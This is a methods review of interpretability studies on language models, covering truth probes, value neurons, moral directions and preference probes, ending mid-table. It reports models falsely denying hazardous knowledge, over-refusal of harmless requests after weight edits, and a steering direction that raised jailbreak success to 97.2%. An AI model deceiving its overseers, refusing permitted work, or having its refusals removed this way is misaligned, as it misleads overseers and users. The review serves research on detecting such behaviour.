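Negation causes a similar problem. Many early truth probes learned only from affirmative statements such as "Paris is in France", and they often failed on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explain this with two directions in the activations. They describe the activation for a statement as

activation ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

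where μ is an average, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G tracks truth in general. The direction t_P depends on the product τp, which is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". It therefore tracks whether the city and the country belong together, whatever the statement claims about them.

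In affirmative statements p is always 1, so the two directions coincide and truth moves the activation along t_G + t_P. In negated statements, truth moves it along t_G − t_P. If a probe learns the first direction, its response to truth in negated statements is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

This is negative if t_P is the longer vector, and the probe then gets negated statements backwards.

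The remedy is to train on both kinds of statement, estimate the two directions separately and use t_G to detect truth. *Truth is Universal* reports 95% accuracy for this method and 79% for logistic regression in 52 scenarios where a model told its own lies.

More recent results are mixed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%, so the formula predicts this reversal. The two explained equal shares at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed. In the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P, and probes trained only on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones.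 Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing, not a general property of truth directions.

They also found that truth directions transfer poorly to harder statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, whereas one trained on lists of five scored 0.82.

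*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested a two-dimensional probe on four kinds of lie told by language models. The probe's average AUROC was 0.48, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression. When models falsely denied having hazardous knowledge, both probes scored about 0.14, so they usually ranked the lies as more honest than the honest answers. Probes trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half averaged 0.93, so the activations contained a usable signal. This is not a direct test of Bürger and colleagues' method, because the two-dimensional probe was trained on different data, including chat replies with fabricated facts.

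Correcting for negation does not remove other confounders. The first two probes in the table of lie detectors were trained on both affirmative and negated statements, and they still scored 0.07 and 0.11 on compliance.

### Contrasts that compete with the target

An arbitrary contrast between kitchens and gardens would not have exposed any of these confounders. Suppose a probe's score rises by a when an answer is true and by b when it is obedient. The average difference between true and false answers is a + b if all the true answers are obedient and all the false ones disobedient, and a − b if the reverse holds. Hypothetical differences of 2.0 and −1.2 would give a = 0.4 and b = 1.6, so four-fifths of the original difference came from obedience. Kitchens and gardens differ in neither truth nor obedience, so the probe would score them about equally, and the difference of 2.0 would look specific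 to truth.

Beating unrelated contrasts is not enough to justify naming a probe after its target. The baseline should also include contrasts built from properties that tend to accompany the target, such as obedience, likelihood or agreement with the user. The researcher can keep the target from raising the baseline by holding it constant, for example by comparing obedient and disobedient answers that are all true.

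### Evidence from transfer

Some probes succeed even when researchers separate the competing explanations, and that success is strong evidence that they track truth. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on short facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. It then separated true from false answers about moon landings and medieval medicine, under prompts where answering truthfully meant disobeying the prompt and the true answer was usually less likely. Its AUROC was at least 0.90 in all three models, whereas a probe that tracked only obedience or likelihood should have scored below 0.5.

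In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model may have a general truth direction even if a probe trained on one kind of truth fails on another, because the probe may not have found that direction. They trained separate probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics in Llama 3.3 70B, and each probe worked well on the other four. But the probes scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to please the user or when the prompt asked it to play a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

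That last result is weaker than successful transfer, because the probe had training examples from every dataset. It is also hard to interpret because Ying and colleagues label true statements in the dishonest-person dataset as lies, on the grounds that the user expects false ones. A direction that fits both these labels and the ordinary ones may track what the context calls for rather than literal truth. When the team steered Llama-3.1-8B along a general direction, the model became slightly worse at preferring correct answers to wrong ones, while most dataset-specific directions made it slightly better.

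A probe's successful transfer to new cases rules out only the explanations that predict it would fail on them. In the persona dataset, the truth always matches the assistant's usual answer, because Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the default assistant answers correctly. That suits their aim of detecting departures from the usual answer. To find out whether a probe tracks the truth itself, a researcher would need questions that the model consistently gets wrong.

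## Neurons said to encode values

A truth probe combines many units, so its success does not show what any single unit encodes. Some researchers make the narrower claim that they have identified individual neurons that encode values. In this work, "value" can mean either a goal that people consider important, such as tradition or security, or, as in reinforcement learning, the reward that an agent can expect from its current situation.

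### Selecting neurons for ten human values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz divides human values into ten types, including Achievement, Conformity, Power, Security and Tradition. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons associated with each type, to find out whether a model uses the same ones when it expresses a value unprompted ("intrinsic" expression) as when a prompt asks for that value.

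They ran 26,334 real user questions through each model, once with an empty system prompt and once with a prompt such as "You value Stimulation". GPT-4o-mini then sorted the responses by whether they expressed the value. In each condition, the team subtracted the mean activation for responses without the value from the mean for responses with it. This gave two vectors per value, v_int and v_prompt.

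An MLP neuron affects the residual stream by adding a fixed vector w, its output weights, multiplied by its activation. The team scored each neuron by how much of w lies in the plane of the two value vectors:

score = length of the projection of w onto the plane of v_int and v_prompt

They kept the top 15% of neurons and drew two perpendicular axes in the plane. One axis follows what v_int and v_prompt have in common, and neurons within 30° of it count as shared. The other follows their difference. Neurons within 30° of its intrinsic end count as intrinsic-only, and those within 30° of the opposite end count as prompted-only.

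This procedure always returns a list of neurons, as a contrast localizer does. The number of shared neurons in Qwen2.5-7B ranged from 5,663 to 36,929 depending on the thresholds. The score also depends on the length of w, so a neuron with large output weights can rank high for almost any pair of vectors. Activations in the Qwen and Llama models can be negative, which reverses a neuron's contribution, so a neuron labelled "prompted-only" sometimes pushes towards the intrinsic end.

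To see what the neurons do, Han and colleagues multiplied their activations by a constant and gave the models a questionnaire about Schwartz's values. These are the average changes on its six-point scale across five languages:

| Model (multiplier) | Shared neurons | Intrinsic-only | Prompted-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (7) | +1.44 | +0.39 | +0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2) | +0.72 | +0.47 | +0.64 |
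| Qwen2.5-1.5B (2) | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.37 |

In the smallest model, scores rose slightly in English and fell in the other four languages. In the two larger models, all three groups raised the scores, and the shared neurons raised them most. The shared group is also the largest, so a fair comparison would need groups of equal size.

All these changes are relative to the unaltered model, as are the results of a further test that compared three ways of selecting 100 neurons. Neither comparison shows the effect of amplifying the same number of random neurons. A rise in the Security score would be good evidence of specificity only if amplifying the neurons for another value, such as Hedonism, raised that score much less.

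The study did use random baselines to check the geometry of the shared axes. Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other. For Qwen2.5-7B, with the values grouped into four broad domains, the shared axes fit the circle with an R² of 0.71, compared with 0.56 for random directions. With all ten values separate, the shared axes scored 0.29 and random directions 0.23. In the other two models, the shared axes barely outscored random directions, at 0.244 against 0.239 and 0.254 against 0.247.

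The prompted-only neurons may instead reflect an effect of prompting that is common to all ten values. The difference between v_prompt and v_int pointed in a similar direction for every value, with an average cosine of 0.48. Adding the average of these differences to Llama's activations raised the success rate of jailbreak prompts on one benchmark from 13.3% to 97.2%. Han and colleagues interpret this direction as compliance with instructions, but adding it also lowered Llama's accuracy on simple formatting instructions from 30% to 15%, so it may weaken refusals more than it strengthens obedience. Under either interpretation, a neuron on the prompted-only list for Security may have little to do with security.

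### What activates the neurons

GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the ten passages, out of 50,000 short pieces of web text, that activated it most. Here are some of the descriptions, shortened, for neurons that ranked near the top for their value:

| Model | Value | Group | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tradition | Shared | Religion, faith and religious communities |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Security | Prompted-only | Danger, warning, fear or threats |
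| Qwen2.5-7B | Stimulation | Shared | Technology, software features and computer interfaces |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Achievement | Shared | Scorpion, a character in the game Mortal Kombat |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-Direction | Shared | Mathematical notation |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-Direction | Shared | Names of countries and regions |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-Direction | Prompted-only | Common nouns and function words |

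Han and colleagues call the shared neurons in Qwen2.5-7B highly interpretable and cite a Security neuron that responds to risk and safety. But the three shared Security neurons in their table respond to names of organisations, to capitalised names, and to things that exceed a limit. Conformity and Power have the same three shared neurons, although Schwartz defines Conformity as restraint and Power as status and dominance. A neuron that ranks high for both cannot be specific to either. The same neurons may recur because they have large output weights.

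When the team kept the top 1% of neurons by score, 8.7% had descriptions recognisably linked to values, compared with 5.0% when they kept the top 30%. The broader selection starts from almost a third of all neurons, so 5.0% may be close to the share among neurons in general. If so, the strict selection less than doubles that share. Describing a random sample of neurons in the same way would show whether this estimate is right.

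The neurons may still play a part in expressing values, despite their odd descriptions. A neuron can serve several functions, and the ten passages that activate it most strongly may reveal only one. A neuron for place names might also respond moderately to talk of independence, and those moderate responses might matter in conversations about values. Also, the selection method used what a neuron adds to the residual stream, while the descriptions concern what activates it, so a neuron could respond to mathematical notation and still push the model towards independent-minded answers.

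But the same reasoning undermines the label "value neuron". If a neuron responds mainly to mathematical notation and contributes a little to Self-Direction, the name "Self-Direction neuron" describes only a small part of what it does. The evidence supports the weaker claim that these neurons can shift the model's output along a direction associated with a value.

### Neurons that predict success

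*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) uses "value" to mean expected reward. The reward is 1 if the model's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the value of a partly written answer is the probability that it will end up correct. This value is a forecast rather than a preference, since a model could predict that it will fail without treating failure as bad.

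The "neurons" here are coordinates of the residual stream. The team trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict success from all the coordinates at a layer of the model, then ranked the coordinates by the total size of the probe's weights on them. The team called the top 1% "value neurons". The probe predicted success about as well from these as from all the coordinates.

A small set of neurons can be sufficient without being special, because correlated coordinates carry much of the same information. New probes trained on random sets of the same size would be a useful comparison. The forecasts made before the model had written anything were also only modestly accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone scored 0.62, and in one of the four models it beat the value neurons on both benchmarks.

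The team tested the neurons by setting the top 1% in a single layer to zero in a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained for mathematical reasoning. Averaged over four layers, this reduced accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 75.2% to 20.3%, while setting random neurons to zero reduced it only to 74.6%. Outliers don't obviously explain the drop, since removing the coordinates with massive activations in one of these layers had almost no effect.

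Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four points, which Xu and colleagues take as tentative evidence that the neurons are specific to reward. Another possible explanation is that one error can spoil a long mathematical solution, whereas a factual answer may need only a few words. It is also unclear why losing a forecast of success would stop a model from doing arithmetic. The coordinates may carry information that the reasoning needs and that also predicts success.

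### How much overlap to expect

If the value neurons are a stable feature of a model, probes trained on different datasets should find the same ones. Xu and colleagues measured this with

overlap = neurons on both lists / neurons on at least one list

Across three datasets of mathematics and science questions, the overlap was consistently higher than for lists drawn uniformly at random. For the top 1% of coordinates, the overlap between the original Qwen-2.5-7B and each of two models trained further from it was 0.28 to 0.29, compared with 0.005 for uniform selection. Each list had 36 coordinates, so about 16 were shared.

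Uniform selection is a weak null because it assumes that every coordinate is equally likely to be listed, whereas some may rank high in many unrelated lists. Starting every probe from the same random weights could have a similar effect, because coordinates with slightly larger starting weights would have an advantage each time.

Suppose a layer has N = 4,000 coordinates and each list contains k = 40. Under uniform selection, two lists share 40 × 40 / 4,000 = 0.4 coordinates on average. Now suppose that a subset of F coordinates is favoured, and that every list takes a = 30 of its members at random from this subset and the other 10 at random from the rest. The expected number in common is

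a² / F + (k − a)² / (N − F)

and the overlap grows as the favoured subset shrinks:

| Favoured subset | Expected number in common | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None (uniform selection) | 0.4 | 0.005 |
| 200 coordinates | 4.5 | 0.06 |
| 100 coordinates | 9.0 | 0.13 |
| 50 coordinates | 18.0 | 0.29 |

With 50 favoured coordinates, the overlap is about as large as the one Xu and colleagues found, even though no list in the example is related to reward.

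A stronger null is the overlap with neurons ranked for an unrelated quantity, using the same layer and the same kind of probe, because neurons that rank high for everything would also rank high for that quantity. Xu and colleagues made this comparison with a probe for the next token. Its top 1% of neurons overlapped with the value neurons by only 0.7%, compared with 0.5% for uniform selection, which is evidence against a subset of neurons that ranks high for everything.

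The evidence would be stronger if the next-token list were known to be reproducible. An unstable list would overlap with any other list at about the chance rate, even if the same subset of neurons dominated the lists for simpler quantities. Removing the next-token neurons did not lower accuracy, but arbitrarily picked neurons would also be expected to give that result. Question length would be a harder test because it is a single number, like expected reward, and partly predicts success. If the neurons ranked for length overlapped with the value neurons by 0.28, the overlap between datasets would no longer be a reason to link the neurons to reward.

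### Comparing methods of selection

A reproducible list can still contain the wrong neurons. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways of ranking the rows of a model's weight matrices. Each row produces one number in a layer's output, and setting the row to zero removes that number.

Three of the methods use attribution. The first, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divides credit for the output among components, layer by layer, back to the input. The second is integrated gradients, which Adebayo and colleagues tested on images. The third averages the ranks from the other two. The baselines rank rows by the size of their weights, by weights multiplied by the typical size of their inputs (a method called Wanda), by mean activation, or at random.

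If a ranking is good, removing the lowest rows should do little harm. The team measured harm by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. It was 10.6 for the intact Llama-3.1-8B:

| Ranking method | Perplexity, lowest 10% removed | Perplexity, lowest 30% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two attribution ranks | 16 | 66 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 98 |
| LRP | 219 | 830 |
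| Mean activation | 8,689 | 139,874 |
| Wanda | about 20,000 | 360,083 |
| Random | about 40,000 | 762,286 |
| Weight size | about 2.2 million | about 1.1 million |

Attribution did far better than the baselines, although removing 30% of the rows badly damaged the model under every method. Mean activation did poorly despite being very consistent. The 30% of rows it selected using 8 text samples overlapped by 0.93 with those it selected using 128, compared with only 0.64 for LRP. Overlap between datasets therefore shows that a method keeps finding the same units, but they may be the wrong ones.

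### Random neurons from the same layers

A ranking method can beat random selection by choosing the right layers, even if its choices within each layer are no better than random. A uniform random set is spread evenly over the network, so comparing a method with it cannot show whether the advantage comes from the choice of layers or the choice of units within them. A layer-matched random set contains as many units from each layer as the method selected, but chosen at random.

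The two controls gave very different results in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing 30% of the rows uniformly at random gave a perplexity of 762,286. Removing random rows with the same distribution across layers as LRP's selection gave 459, which is better than the 830 from removing the rows LRP selected. On this test, LRP's entire advantage over uniform selection came from its choice of layers. Integrated gradients also chose well within layers, since removing its rows gave 98, compared with 1,301 for random rows matched to it by layer. Eswar and colleagues compare both controls only with the averaged ranking, so their comparison doesn't show that LRP did worse than its layer-matched control.

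They also tested whether attribution could find rows related to refusing harmful requests. They scored each row by how much it pushed the model towards openings such as "Sure" and away from openings such as "Unfortunately", then subtracted the score on harmless requests from the score on harmful ones. A penalty protected rows that were important for ordinary text. Removing the 1% to 10% of rows with the highest scores should then make the model refuse more harmful requests. These are the refusal rates for LRP's rows and for layer-matched random rows, averaged over three random sets:

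| Type of harmful request | LRP's rows removed | Layer-matched random rows removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56% | 0.5% |

The choice of rows within layers clearly matters here. But the random selection did nothing to protect ordinary text, so removing those rows may have produced few refusals partly because it damaged the model more. This concern is strongest for medical and legal requests, where the team removed 10% of the rows and even LRP's selection reduced accuracy on a mathematics benchmark to about zero. A closer control would run the whole procedure, including the penalty, on an unrelated contrast, such as requests about cooking versus football.

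The effect also extended to harmless requests. Edits based on attribution raised the refusal rate from 30% to between 57% and 88% on a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Different neurons with the same effect

LRP and integrated gradients both produced refusals, but their top 1% of rows had an overlap of only 0.03 to 0.06. At an overlap of 0.05, each list shares about a tenth of its rows with the other. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows are sufficient to produce refusal, but do not claim that any one set is necessary.

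Neither list can therefore be called the model's refusal neurons. Low overlap between the neurons found in two studies of values would count against a claim to have found the only neurons responsible. It would not refute either study, because changing the neurons on either list could still have the reported effect. A claim about a single neuron needs its own evidence, such as the effect of changing that neuron alone compared with changing similar neurons in the same layer.

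Two sets of neurons with the same effect may also work in different ways. A model can start refusing because it detects harm more readily, because it has become more cautious about everything, or because it no longer tends to open with "Sure". Similarly, the shared and prompted-only neurons that raised Llama's questionnaire scores may both encode the values, or amplifying either group may make the model more likely to answer that any description in the questionnaire fits it.

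## Moral directions compared with non-moral ones

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares probes trained for six kinds of moral concern with probes for six concepts unrelated to morality, which serve as a baseline of arbitrary contrasts.

The moral concerns come from Moral Foundations Theory in psychology, which divides morality into six foundations: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson wanted to know whether a model has one detector for all moral content, an unrelated representation for each foundation, or distinct but related representations.

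### Six probes and their directions

Each foundation had 40 sentence pairs, each with one moral and one neutral sentence matched for length, structure and topic. For example, "She betrayed the woman" was paired with "She greeted the woman". The main model was OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers and 2,048 residual-stream coordinates. At each layer, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence, trained a linear probe on 32 of the pairs and tested it on the other eight.

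Such a probe has 2,049 parameters and is trained on 64 sentences, so it could fit almost any labelling of them, even a random one. Only its accuracy on the test sentences is informative. All six probes reached 100% at their best layer, but with 16 test sentences a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

The main evidence is the geometry of the probes. A probe's weights form a vector w that points from neutral towards moral sentences, and for two foundations i and j

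cosine = (wᵢ · wⱼ) / (|wᵢ| |wⱼ|)

The average cosine over the 15 pairs of foundations was 0.26 at layer 7 and between 0.22 and 0.27 at every layer. An average near 1 would suggest a single moral detector, and one near 0 six unrelated detectors. The measured values are far above the roughly 0.02 typical of random directions, so the foundations have something in common. But this could be a "not neutral" component, which any six probes that separate unusual sentences from neutral ones might share.

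### The non-moral battery

To test this, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for sentiment, register (such as formal or informal style), grammaticality, tense, number and topic. They had the same number of training pairs and their own matched sentences. A further version compared six non-moral concepts with a single set of 40 neutral statements. These are the mean cosines at layer 7, averaged over repeated resampling of the training pairs, which lowers the moral figure from 0.26 to 0.24:

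| Six directions | Mean cosine | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral concepts, each with its own matched sentences | 0.013 | 0.005 to 0.020 |
| Moral foundations, each with its own matched sentences | 0.24 | 0.22 to 0.25 |
| Non-moral concepts, all with the same neutral statements | 0.53 | 0.51 to 0.55 |

All six non-moral probes in the first row reached 100% accuracy at their best layer, so a failure to detect the concepts does not explain their low cosine similarity. The method alone therefore does not produce a shared component.

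The last row shows how easily a different design can produce one. Suppose that a₁ and a₂ are the average activations for two unrelated concepts, n is the average for neutral text, and all three vectors have equal length and are at right angles. The directions a₁ − n and a₂ − n then have a cosine of

|n|² / (|n|² + |n|²) = 0.5

because both contain −n. Giving each concept its own matched sentences avoids this.

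The same problem affects the study's replication on 30 published moral vignettes. There, Reblitz-Richardson compared all six foundations with one shared neutral baseline, found mean cosines of 0.42 to 0.62 in a larger OLMo model, and treated the positive sign as a successful replication. But six non-moral concepts would probably also have positive cosines under this design.

The choice of baseline matters just as much in an experiment on dilemmas that set two foundations against each other. On average, 9.1% of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane spanned by its two foundations' directions. This is about 90 times the share for a random vector, but only 2.3 times the 3.9% that lay in planes spanned by the directions of foundations not involved in the dilemma.

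### Emotion, vocabulary and family resemblance

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the shared component is specific to morality relative to the battery, but notes that it could be emotional salience, because moral sentences also tend to be emotional. The battery cannot rule this out because sentiment is its only emotional concept, and detecting a component shared by emotional concepts requires the cosine between at least two of them. Reblitz-Richardson proposes but does not test matched pairs for positive and negative emotion.

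A broader weakness is that the foundations are all kinds of morality, whereas tense, register and topic are not related in this way. Six kinds of illness, each with matched sentences about healthy people, would probably also have a positive mean cosine, so the figure of 0.013 does not show that moral concepts have more in common than other related concepts do. Six emotions, such as fear, grief and joy, would make a better comparison set because they are related and would also test for emotional salience.

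Even a component specific to morality might only track moral words. In an earlier paper, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) warns that a probe can separate pairs like "betrayed" and "greeted" from vocabulary alone. The paper includes 200 harder pairs in which milder words take their moral meaning from context, as when someone lies to protect or to humiliate a brother. A classifier given only the individual words scored 63% on them. Measuring the six foundations with pairs of this kind would better test whether the model represents more than moral vocabulary.

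### A prediction that could not pass

Moral Foundations Theory also predicts two clusters of foundations. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind groups together. If the model shared this structure, directions should be more similar within a cluster than between clusters. At layer 7, the mean cosine was 0.265 within clusters and 0.260 between them. Liberty and authority, which belong to different clusters, had one of the highest cosines, at 0.32.

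Reblitz-Richardson tested the difference by trying every way to divide the six foundations into two groups of three. There are 20 ways to choose three foundations, but this counts each division twice, so only 10 are distinct. Even if the predicted division had the largest difference, the p-value would be 1/10, so the test could never reach 0.05, however many sentences the study used. With eight foundations in two groups of four, there would be 35 divisions and the lowest possible p-value would be 0.029.

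The p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, and the predicted division never ranked above fourth. The tiny difference at layer 7 is not evidence that the groups exist, though these results don't prove that they are absent.

The paper instead emphasises a link between care and sanctity, which a clustering algorithm grouped together at 10 of 16 layers. Yet the cosine between them is below average at all three layers for which the paper prints every cosine. The algorithm may have grouped them because neither was close to anything else.

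### Every expert responds to morality

In *Output Dilution*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for moral specialists among the experts of OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model with 64 experts in each of 16 layers. A separate probe for each expert used that expert's output to classify sentences as moral or neutral. Of the 1,024 probes, 1,020 scored above 75% and the other four scored 72% to 75%. At layer 14, every expert scored above 84%.

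A researcher who tested only one of these experts could have correctly reported that it responds to morality. But every other expert does too, so the finding would not have justified calling that one a moral expert.

The uniformity is largely a result of the method. Reblitz-Richardson bypassed the router, the component that chooses experts for each token, and gave all the experts in a layer the same input. If moral and neutral sentences can already be distinguished in that input, most functions applied to it will preserve some of the difference. Experts with random weights would be a useful baseline, and many of them would probably pass as well.

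A high score also does not mean that the experts contribute much moral information to the model, because a linear probe can amplify even a tiny difference in their output. The experts' combined output varied across texts 74 times less, on average, than the MLP output of a similar model without experts.

The router might still send moral text to particular experts. The largest difference in any expert's average routing probability between moral and neutral sentences was 1.8 percentage points, which Reblitz-Richardson calls negligible. But with 64 experts the average probability is 1.6%, so this could be a substantial change for one expert. It is also the largest of 1,024 differences. Repeating the calculation for a non-moral contrast would show whether a difference this large is unusual.

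### Moral violations and breaches of convention

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of five foundations (all except liberty), the study took the mean activation for scenarios about the foundation and subtracted the mean for scenarios about breaches of social convention. This is a stricter contrast than moral against neutral text, because both sides describe behaviour that people might disapprove of.

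The convention scenarios are still shorter, averaging 11.9 words, while the averages for the foundations range from 12.6 to 14.7. Yu and colleagues found that the moral scenarios were not consistently more negative in sentiment. But the standard deviation of the sentiment scores was 0.13 for conventions and 0.21 to 0.31 for the foundations, so the moral scenarios were probably more emotional, whether positive or negative. Emotional salience is therefore a possible explanation here too.

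The team then projected Reddit posts onto these directions. Posts that people had labelled with a foundation tended to score higher than the comparison posts. In the models without instruction tuning, the two groups differed by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. However, each figure comes from the layer with the largest difference of the expected sign. In the untuned Llama-3.1-8B, the difference had the opposite sign in a third of the layers. A non-moral direction would also show some separation if its best layer were selected this way, so the smaller figures are hard to interpret.

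Yu and colleagues also steered the models along each direction and measured their answers to a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the relevant score rose almost linearly with steering strength at the selected layer. The choice of layer again favours a positive result, because the team picked the one with the steepest positive slope among those with a good linear fit. Small changes to activations in any direction often have roughly linear effects, and even a random vector would probably raise the score at some layer.

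As a baseline, the team measured how similar sparse-autoencoder features were to an arbitrary direction. In the Llama models, the features most similar to the moral directions scored well above this baseline, but one that the team assigned to authority responds to job titles such as "assistant professor".

This study did not find the two predicted groups either. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, and loyalty was close to authority in all of them. Loyalty and authority also had the highest cosine at layer 7 in Reblitz-Richardson's study. This agreement across different prompts and models is better evidence against the predicted groups than the test with ten divisions.

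### Strong sources and easy targets

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested Schwartz's circular arrangement of values, using a version with 20 values spaced 18° apart. For each value, they used 200 questions, each paired with an answer expressing the value and a neutral one. They computed a steering vector for each value with seven methods. Four derive the vector from differences in activations, and three optimise it to produce the desired answers.

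Before comparing the 20 vectors, the team subtracted the average of the 20 vectors from each one to remove what they share, such as the difference between an opinionated answer and a neutral one. The team then computed the rank correlation between the vectors' cosines and those expected from the circle. In Qwen3.5-9B without instruction tuning, it was 0.27 to 0.51 for the activation-based methods and 0.03 to 0.12 for the others. It was 0.22 for the model's raw activations, so the activation-based methods strengthened a pattern that was already there.

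The reported p-value of below 10⁻¹³ for the highest correlation is calculated as if the 190 pairs of values were independent, but they come from only 20 vectors. Randomly reassigning the value names to the vectors would give a more appropriate null distribution.

The team also tested whether steering towards one value affects the others as the circle predicts. T(b, b′) is the change in how often the model picks the answer expressing value b′ after steering towards value b. Some values are strong sources that raise almost everything, and some are easy targets that rise under almost any steering. Either could look like a relationship between two particular values. Abootorabi and colleagues therefore subtract the average for each source and the average for each target, a correction called two-way centring. In its standard form, the overall average is added back because it would otherwise be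 subtracted twice:

residual = T(b, b′) − source average − target average + overall average

Suppose that steering towards achievement raises power by 12 points. If it raises other values by 10 points on average, the average steering vector raises power by 7, and the average effect across all vectors and values is 5, the residual is 12 − 10 − 7 + 5 = 0. The 12-point gain is therefore no evidence that achievement and power are related, because it is exactly what we would expect if the achievement vector has large effects in general and power is easy to raise.

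Centring also changes the meaning of a negative result. If achievement raises universalism by 6 points and universalism's average as a target is 5, the residual is still 6 − 10 − 5 + 5 = −4. A negative residual therefore shows only that steering helps an opposing value less than expected, not that it suppresses that value.

After centring, the activation-based methods followed the circle, while the results for the other methods were close to zero. Both kinds of method steered towards the intended value with similar success, so measuring only that success would not have revealed the difference.

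In another test with moral foundations, the activation-based vectors were more similar within the two predicted groups than between them, by 0.04 to 0.10. This conflicts with the other two studies. The team used a revised theory that puts two foundations in one group and four in the other. There are only 15 ways to divide six foundations like this, so a permutation test could not have given a p-value as low as 0.05 here either.

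### Contrasts that could change the conclusions

The conclusions of Yu and colleagues are the most vulnerable to this comparison. A researcher could build directions for cooking and football, choose the best layer for each in the same way, and repeat the Reddit and steering tests. If the cooking direction raised the care score as much as the care direction did, the claim that the moral directions control moral answers would fail. Yu and colleagues also take the separate directions as support for the theory that morality has several dimensions, not only harm. But scenarios about harm on trains and scenarios about harm in offices would probably have separate directions too, although both concern harm.

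Reblitz-Richardson's finding that the six foundations share a component would probably hold under further contrasts, but the claim that this component is specifically moral might not hold if it were tested against a range of emotions. The study's steering results are more open to doubt because, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, they lack a random-direction control. By contrast, the conclusion that no expert specialises in morality would be stronger if every expert also responded to cooking.

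*Steering Geometry* tested both kinds of method on the same values and data, so an unrelated contrast is unlikely to overturn the difference between them. It could change how we interpret the match with Schwartz's circle. Neighbouring values on the circle often concern similar subjects, and the paper's check with paraphrased text changes the wording but keeps the subjects. A researcher could arrange 20 ordinary topics by similarity, with tennis near football and far from baking, and repeat both tests. If the vectors and the centred transfer followed that arrangement as well as they follow Schwartz's circle, similarity of topic could explain the match without a representation of values.

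## Preference probes and valence vectors

Researchers derived the moral directions described so far from texts they had sorted by subject. To study preferences, they can instead look for activations that predict the model's own choices. They can also use emotional texts to build a vector for valence (how good or bad a state is), then test whether adding the vector changes the model's choices.

### Predicting choices from activations

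Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and had the model choose which one to complete. The pool of 6,000 tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, mathematics problems and harmful requests. From the choices, the team estimated a utility μ for each task with a Thurstonian model, which assumes that a task's appeal varies somewhat from one choice to the next. In its standard form,

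P(task i beats task j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where σ² is the variance of a task's appeal. If two tasks differ by 1 in utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model picks the better one 84% of the time.

The team then showed the model one task at a time and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from the residual stream at the end of the prompt. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and measured utilities was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When the team left a whole topic out of the training data, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872, respectively.

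A probe could do well here without detecting any preference. The default assistant tends to avoid harmful requests, so a probe that only recognises harmful requests can predict their low utility. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a text-only baseline, a second probe for the same utilities that used vectors from the text-embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B. These vectors represent a text much better than word counts do. The probes on Gemma and Qwen still beat this baseline, and by a wider margin on the left-out topics.

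The activations therefore add information that this encoder and a linear probe do not provide. A stronger encoder might provide it, since this one is smaller than both language models. In one comparison, the encoder separated harmful from benign tasks better than the preference probes did at the end of the user's message.

The preference probe also scored true statements higher than false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. Gilg and colleagues present this as generalisation to a new kind of preference. But the result is weak evidence that the probe detects what the model values, because the text encoder separated true from false statements about as well when given them as the assistant's replies.

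### Scores that reverse under an evil persona

A better test keeps the task fixed and changes what the model should prefer. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and paired each with a benign request on the same topic. They added a reply that fulfilled the request and measured the probe's score at the end of that reply, first for the default assistant and then with a prompt describing Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty. These are the average differences in Gemma, harmful minus benign:

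| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona |
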